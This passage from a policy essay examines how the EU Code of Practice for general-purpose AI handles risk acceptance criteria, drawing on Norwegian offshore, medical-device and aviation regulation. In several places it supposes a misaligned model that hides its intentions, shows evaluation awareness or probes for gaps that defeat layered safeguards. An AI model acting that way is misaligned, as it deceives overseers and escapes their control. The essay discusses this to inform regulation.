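One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of Astra's abilities. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have completed it. This may overstate the model's abilities, but counting refusals as failures could have hidden a dangerous ability. Another example is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better tests alone would not have determined how much loss of monitoring OpenAI should accept.

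For the acceptance step, such a list could include the share of misaligned models that a provider's tests must catch, the allowance the provider makes for evaluation awareness, and the chance of misalignment it will accept. A provider with lenient criteria would have to disclose them in a form that let the AI Office compare them with other providers' criteria. But if all providers chose similarly lenient criteria, the AI Office would have no outlier to challenge.

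Martino Lena wants the list in the next revision of the Code. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027.

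## Who should set the limit: other industries and proposals for AI

The AI Office can question a provider's acceptance criteria, but no rule sets the maximum acceptable risk. Norway has regulated offshore oil and gas in a similar way for more than 30 years. Companies must write their own risk acceptance criteria, and three reports since 2020 have examined how well this works.

### The Norwegian rule

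Norwegian offshore regulation is based on the internal control principle, which makes the company that runs an installation responsible for finding and controlling its hazards. The company must document a management system for doing this. The regulator supervises the system but leaves most of the solutions to the company, because the company knows its own installation best. The Code relies on AI providers for much the same reason.

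The duty to set criteria dates from 1991. The current rule, *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* from the Norwegian regulator Havtil (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority), requires operators to set upper limits for risk to the people on board, to the installation's main safety functions, to the environment from acute pollution, and to third parties. Under the guidance, a company must consider reducing risk further even when the risk is already within the limit.

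The regulator sets a few limits itself. The best known is a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year on the probability that an accident disables a main safety function, such as escape routes or the strength of the structure. In Britain and the Netherlands, the authorities rather than the operators set the acceptance criteria.

### Why a company may tolerate too much risk

In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined the Norwegian practice using expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability. They concluded that criteria written by industry would not in general serve society as a whole, and that if a country wants such criteria, the authorities should write them.

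The argument depends on who bears the losses from an accident. A company counts its own losses, but an accident also harms people who have no stake in the company, which economists call a negative externality. An example with invented numbers shows how much a company's own losses from an AI model can differ from the total losses.

| | The firm | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing the model | €10 billion | €50 billion |
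| Loss in a disaster | €100 billion | €10 trillion |
| Highest chance of disaster worth taking | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected result if the chance is 5% | Gain of €5 billion | Loss of €450 billion |

The highest chance of the loss worth accepting is the gain divided by the loss. When that chance is between 0.5 and 10 percent, releasing the model benefits the firm on average but harms society. This can happen even when the firm is honest and careful, because it is correctly weighing its own gains and losses.

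Making the firm liable for the whole €10 trillion would not help much, because it can't lose more than it owns. Fines have a limited effect too. If the firm had a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be €1.2 billion. Even if the firm were certain to be fined that much, the risk it tolerates would only fall from 10 to 8.8 percent. Lowering it to 0.5 percent would require a fine of €9.5 billion.

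A firm accepts more risk than society would only where most of the loss falls on others. If a failure cost the firm €100 billion and everyone else nothing, society would tolerate a 50 percent chance of it, and the firm would be the more cautious one. Providers therefore have good commercial reasons to prevent outages and embarrassing answers, but much weaker ones to prevent loss of control, where nearly all the harm could fall on other people.

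Companies have a second reason to choose weak criteria. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020), in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier*, an evaluation for the Norwegian regulator, point out that a limit fixed in advance applies whatever it costs to meet, and that the company sets it before knowing what its options will be. Even a company that cares a great deal about safety therefore has a reason to set a lenient limit, which keeps those options open.

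Regulators face the same problem. Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that a regulator that can't foresee the consequences of an ambitious limit will also have to avoid setting one. Having the state set the limit instead of the company removes the externality, but the regulator is still tempted to choose a limit that causes nobody any trouble.

### Limits that companies never reach

Norwegian experience largely fits this argument. Almost all petroleum operators there have chosen the same limit for the average risk to people on board, 10 deaths per 100 million hours, according to *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* (Vinnem, 2021). The hours include time off duty because people live on the installations. Vinnem, a safety consultant, wrote the report to supplement the official evaluation.

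People spent about 55.5 million hours on production installations in 2020. If every installation had been exactly at the companies' limit of 10 deaths per 100 million hours, five or six people would have died that year. (Vinnem's report gives one death every two years, but that corresponds to a limit of 1, not 10.) These installations actually had two fatal accidents in the 20 years from 2001 to 2020. Such statistics can miss rare major accidents, so Vinnem also cites an estimate of slightly more than 1 death per 100 million hours, which includes them. The companies' limit is therefore nearly ten times as high as the estimated risk.

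The limits have stayed the same for more than 20 years, while the risk fell almost tenfold. Abrahamsen and colleagues found few or no examples of operators tightening their criteria over time. Companies used many of their risk analyses to confirm that they met limits they would obviously meet, and the results often came too late to influence the design.

One limit set by the regulator did make a difference. Engineers under pressure to save money would argue for a sturdier design because a later explosion analysis might otherwise put the risk above the limit of 1 in 10,000. Vinnem likewise finds that the regulator's requirements for main safety functions have in practice been the strictest criteria for new installations. This evidence comes from consultants' experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the limits companies wrote themselves had little influence.

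Offshore work nevertheless became much safer. The regulations set some technical minimums that no risk calculation can override, including free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and powerful firefighting systems. Engineering codes and standards also govern many design choices. A lenient acceptance criterion does less damage when so much else constrains the company. Providers of advanced AI models have few comparable constraints, and the acceptance step is the only point at which the Code requires them to decide what is safe enough.

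### The case against fixed limits

Some specialists would rather have no acceptance criteria at all. *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) describes a way to manage offshore risk without them, guided by cost-effectiveness, broadly defined. Aven and Vinnem believed this would work better than limits fixed in advance.

Their approach resembles the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The advantage is that the company has to keep looking for improvements, whereas one with a fixed limit can stop once it is below that limit.

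However, ALARP has the same weakness as the duty to follow the state of the art when nobody can verify a model's alignment. A provider that adopts every reasonable safeguard has done its duty, no matter how much risk remains. The British offshore rules avoid this by combining ALARP with an upper limit that a company may not exceed under any circumstances, which can stop a project even when every reasonable safeguard is in place.

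ALARP has also proved hard to apply. It works only if someone at the company wants to find new safety measures. Companies often judge the measures by a standard cost-benefit analysis, which gives little weight to uncertainty. Vinnem describes "negative ALARP", in which companies use such an analysis to show that they don't need a safety measure already normal in the industry.

By 2021, Vinnem no longer wanted to drop the criteria. Smaller companies with less experience of Norwegian regulation had entered the industry, and the fall in oil prices after 2014 had made companies more anxious to cut costs. Vinnem feared that negative ALARP would spread if the criteria were removed. AI providers are also under heavy financial pressure, which makes a system that depends on their goodwill more fragile.

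A further argument against numerical limits concerns how much anyone knows about the risk. Ersdal, in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a presentation by an official at the regulator, distinguishes three levels of knowledge by what happens when different teams analyse the same risk:

- With strong knowledge, they get the same result whatever methods and data they choose.
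- With medium knowledge, they get the same result only if somebody prescribes the methods and data.
- With weak knowledge, the analysis can give insight and help to compare options, but it can't produce a dependable number.

Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that numerical limits are useful mainly when knowledge about the risk is moderately strong. When knowledge is very strong, a regulator can prescribe a solution that works. When it is weak, the number covers too little of the risk, and companies should concentrate on making their systems robust against surprises.

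Vinnem calls this too sweeping. New installations usually combine familiar parts, so engineers have data on the parts even if nobody has built the whole before. They can also make cautious assumptions and keep a larger distance from the limit. AI providers can do this too, and the Code's safety margin is similar. However, they can't draw on data about parts, because a neural network has no familiar parts with known failure rates.

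### Four ways to regulate

In a later study for the regulator, Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier*, compared four approaches.

| Approach | Who writes the criteria | A weakness the study identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall goals for risk management | Companies, if they want any | Depends on trust that companies want good safety |
| 2. Intermediate solution | The regulator writes some; companies need not add any | Shares the weaknesses of approaches 1 and 3 |
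| 3. Present rules with better methods | Mostly companies, which must justify them | Tends to freeze safety at its present level |
| 4. Present rules with stricter requirements | Companies, at a level the regulator specifies and tightens over time | Hard to apply to new technology that nobody understands well |

Aven and colleagues rated the four approaches on criteria such as continuous improvement, transparency and the cost of changing the rules. They found that none was clearly best and that the choice depends on which criteria a person values most. People who trust the companies will tend to prefer the first approach, and people who don't will tend to prefer the fourth. They note that the lack of a clear winner could be a reason to keep the present rules. Norway has kept them so far. Section 9 last changed in 2018, and the amendments that Havtil (2026) has proposed to the same regulations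 start at section 17.

The Code is closest to the third approach. It is stricter than the Norwegian rule in one respect, because it requires providers to justify their criteria. Abrahamsen and colleagues only recommended that Norway consider such a requirement. But Norwegian companies have to state an upper limit, while the Code does not define "acceptable".

Vinnem favours the fourth approach and suggests requiring oil companies to include their acceptance criteria in their plans for developing a field, which the authorities must already approve. A company that proposed a lenient limit would then risk losing the whole project.

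### Medical devices and aviation

Medical device manufacturers also set their own criteria. They generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability* explains that the standard has a manufacturer's top management define the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. Its sample policy bases the limit on the state of the art, so this industry too can end up judging its risks by its own current practice.

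However, most devices in the EU that carry more than a low risk need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to certify them. Notified bodies examine the manufacturer's risk documents. One common fault they find, according to rapath's guide *Risk management*, is that the manufacturer set its criteria only after estimating the risks. The Code would let a provider do almost the same, because the provider's Framework can be due after most of the tests.

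EU law also limits what a medical device manufacturer may decide. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* explains that the manufacturer must reduce every risk as far as possible, even a negligible one, and that the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. This weighing is easier for a device than for an advanced AI model, because the patient who might be harmed by a faulty pacemaker is also the one who needs it. A loss of control over an AI model could harm people who never used it.

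In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely at most once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

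No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours by test flights alone, since that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of the parts. If a plane has three independent systems for the same task and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

The calculation works only if the systems fail independently. Suppose a provider has three safeguards against a misaligned model, and each one misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same action 1 time in a billion. But a misaligned model, unlike a broken valve, might look for gaps in the safeguards. If it has found a way to hide its intentions that defeats all three, the combined failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

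### What AI lacks

Aviation regulators could choose a number because they had decades of accident statistics and an obvious unit, the flight hour. Neither exists for loss of control of AI. There have been incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but no series of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Incidents with one generation of models may also reveal little about the next.

The lack of a unit of use is an equally serious problem. Suppose a regulator borrowed the aviation figure and allowed one catastrophic failure per billion units of use, and a provider ran 100,000 copies of its model around the clock, which together completed 100 million tasks a day.

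| Unit of exposure | Units in a year | Catastrophes the limit would allow |
|---|---|---|
| An hour in which the model is in service | 8,760 | One in about 114,000 years |
| An hour of work by one copy | 876 million | One about every 14 months |
| A task | 36.5 billion | About 36 a year |

The same number can be very lenient or very strict, depending on whether it applies to each copy of a model, each model or the whole industry. A yearly limit for each model would avoid the problem of counting copies, but the total risk would grow with the number of models. A limit for the whole industry would solve that, but somebody would have to divide it among competitors.

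Even a well-chosen unit works only if risk grows steadily with use, as it roughly does for planes. A misaligned model might behave well for billions of tasks and then cause harm in a single one, when it had the opportunity. All its copies could do this at the same time, since they share the same goals.

In Ersdal's terms, knowledge about loss of control is weak. Two competent teams could study the same model and reach estimates of the risk that differ a hundredfold, and neither could prove the other wrong.

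### Limits set by a regulator or standards body

Henry Papadatos argued in AI Frontiers, just after the Code came out, that future rules should work towards explicit official thresholds for acceptable risk, as in other high-risk industries. Papadatos accepted that regulators would find it hard to define such thresholds for every risk while AI risk management is so young.

Suppose the EU set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a catastrophic loss of control. The model in the earlier examples has a 9.6 percent chance of being misaligned after passing its tests. If the provider estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a misaligned model would get past its safeguards and cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.96 in 10,000 a year, which is within the limit. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the total risk is almost ten times the limit.

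An official limit would prevent a provider from choosing a lenient criterion, but the provider could still meet the limit by using an optimistic estimate of its risk. The limit would therefore help only if someone outside the company also checked how the provider had calculated the risk.

A regulator could partly avoid this problem by setting a limit on something it can measure. It could require, for example, that a provider's alignment tests catch at least 9 in 10 models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and prescribe how to train them. A provider whose tests caught 1 in 20 would have to withhold its model. This approach would treat the problem as one of medium knowledge, where teams get the same result if they use the same method. The agreed method could still be wrong, and then every provider would make the same mistake.

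A standards body could write such a method into a harmonised European standard. Ziosi and colleagues would also involve AI companies, researchers and affected members of the public in defining acceptance criteria. A good reason to include the public is that engineers can estimate a risk better than other people but have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

Many in the industry consider firm rules premature. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025, 46 technology executives asked the EU to pause the obligations for general-purpose models for two years, although their letter concerned the rules in general, not risk limits specifically. The Code's drafters also prioritized flexibility when they dropped their planned common scale for risk tiers.

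The Norwegian studies support part of this objection. A number can give false confidence when knowledge is weak, and companies may work on meeting it instead of understanding the risk. Aven and colleagues warn that strict limits could lead to a game about numbers. But in such cases the Norwegian specialists recommend precaution and robust design rather than simply trusting the company's judgement. The immaturity of the science is a good argument against a limit of 1 in 10,000, but not for letting the provider decide.

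Vinnem's idea of approving companies' criteria could be a compromise. The AI Office already receives each provider's Framework before release. If providers needed the Office's approval for their criteria, it could reject lenient criteria without setting a number of its own. The Office would need a new legal power to do this, and it would have to give reasons that could survive a court challenge.

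### A compulsory tier at which release is refused

The Code's drafters once proposed something close to this, an "unacceptable" tier in their later drafts, which Hugging Face welcomed. The essay that criticised OpenAI's red line for self-improvement goes further and proposes a fixed capability limit with an independent body as the judge.

A tier based on capability deals neatly with unverifiable alignment, because no alignment test or safeguard can get a model above the line released.

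If the tier were compulsory but providers chose its level, they would probably set it well above anything they expected to build soon, just as Norway's oil companies have a limit nearly ten times their estimated risk. A compulsory tier would therefore achieve little unless somebody else set its level.

An external line based on capability would have a drawback, because capability is only a rough guide to risk. In the invented example above, society gains €50 billion from a release and could lose €10 trillion in a disaster. If a very capable model had a 0.1 percent chance of causing the disaster, blocking its release would cost society €40 billion on average. If an equally capable model had a 2 percent chance, blocking its release would save €150 billion on average. Both models would fall in the same capability tier, so the rule would either block both or allow both.

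A hard line would also give the provider a reason to test less thoroughly, since it could lose the product if it discovered an extra ability. The Code's rules on drawing out a model's full abilities would matter even more, and outside evaluators would have to repeat the most important tests.

### Refusal unless safety is shown

Under the third proposal, a provider may not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe. METR's template applies this rule to the internal use of some models by requiring a safety case, and OpenAI has proposed a weaker version for training runs. Neither would change the Code's rule on release.

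The offshore industry has used this method for decades. Britain introduced its safety case rules after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Companies have to document the measures they rejected as well as those they adopted, which Vinnem considers a significant difference from Norway. The regulator must also accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run the installation.

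This rule would be hardest on a model whose alignment cannot be verified. Clean test results would not be enough, so the provider would have to rely on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities or on its safeguards. If neither was sufficient, the provider would have to withhold the model, even though nobody had found anything wrong with it.

Such a rule changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but somebody must still set a limit, because nobody can show that a model carries no risk at all. A regulator would have to say what the provider must prove, for instance that the chance of disaster is below 0.5 percent, and with how much confidence. Otherwise "shown to be safe" would be as open to interpretation as "acceptable" is now.

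Such a law could, however, keep safe models off the market for years, until researchers found better ways to test or contain them. Anthropic also argues against stopping alone, because the least careful developers might then set the pace. That argument is weaker against a law than against a voluntary promise, because every provider that wanted to sell in the EU would face the same rule. But the law would not stop a company from developing the model elsewhere, and perhaps using it internally.

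Someone would also have to judge the safety cases. A provider has far more staff and data than its regulator, and could write a persuasive case for a model it didn't fully understand. Aven and colleagues concluded that every approach they compared requires a high level of expertise from both the regulator and the companies, but the AI Office's evaluation unit is small.
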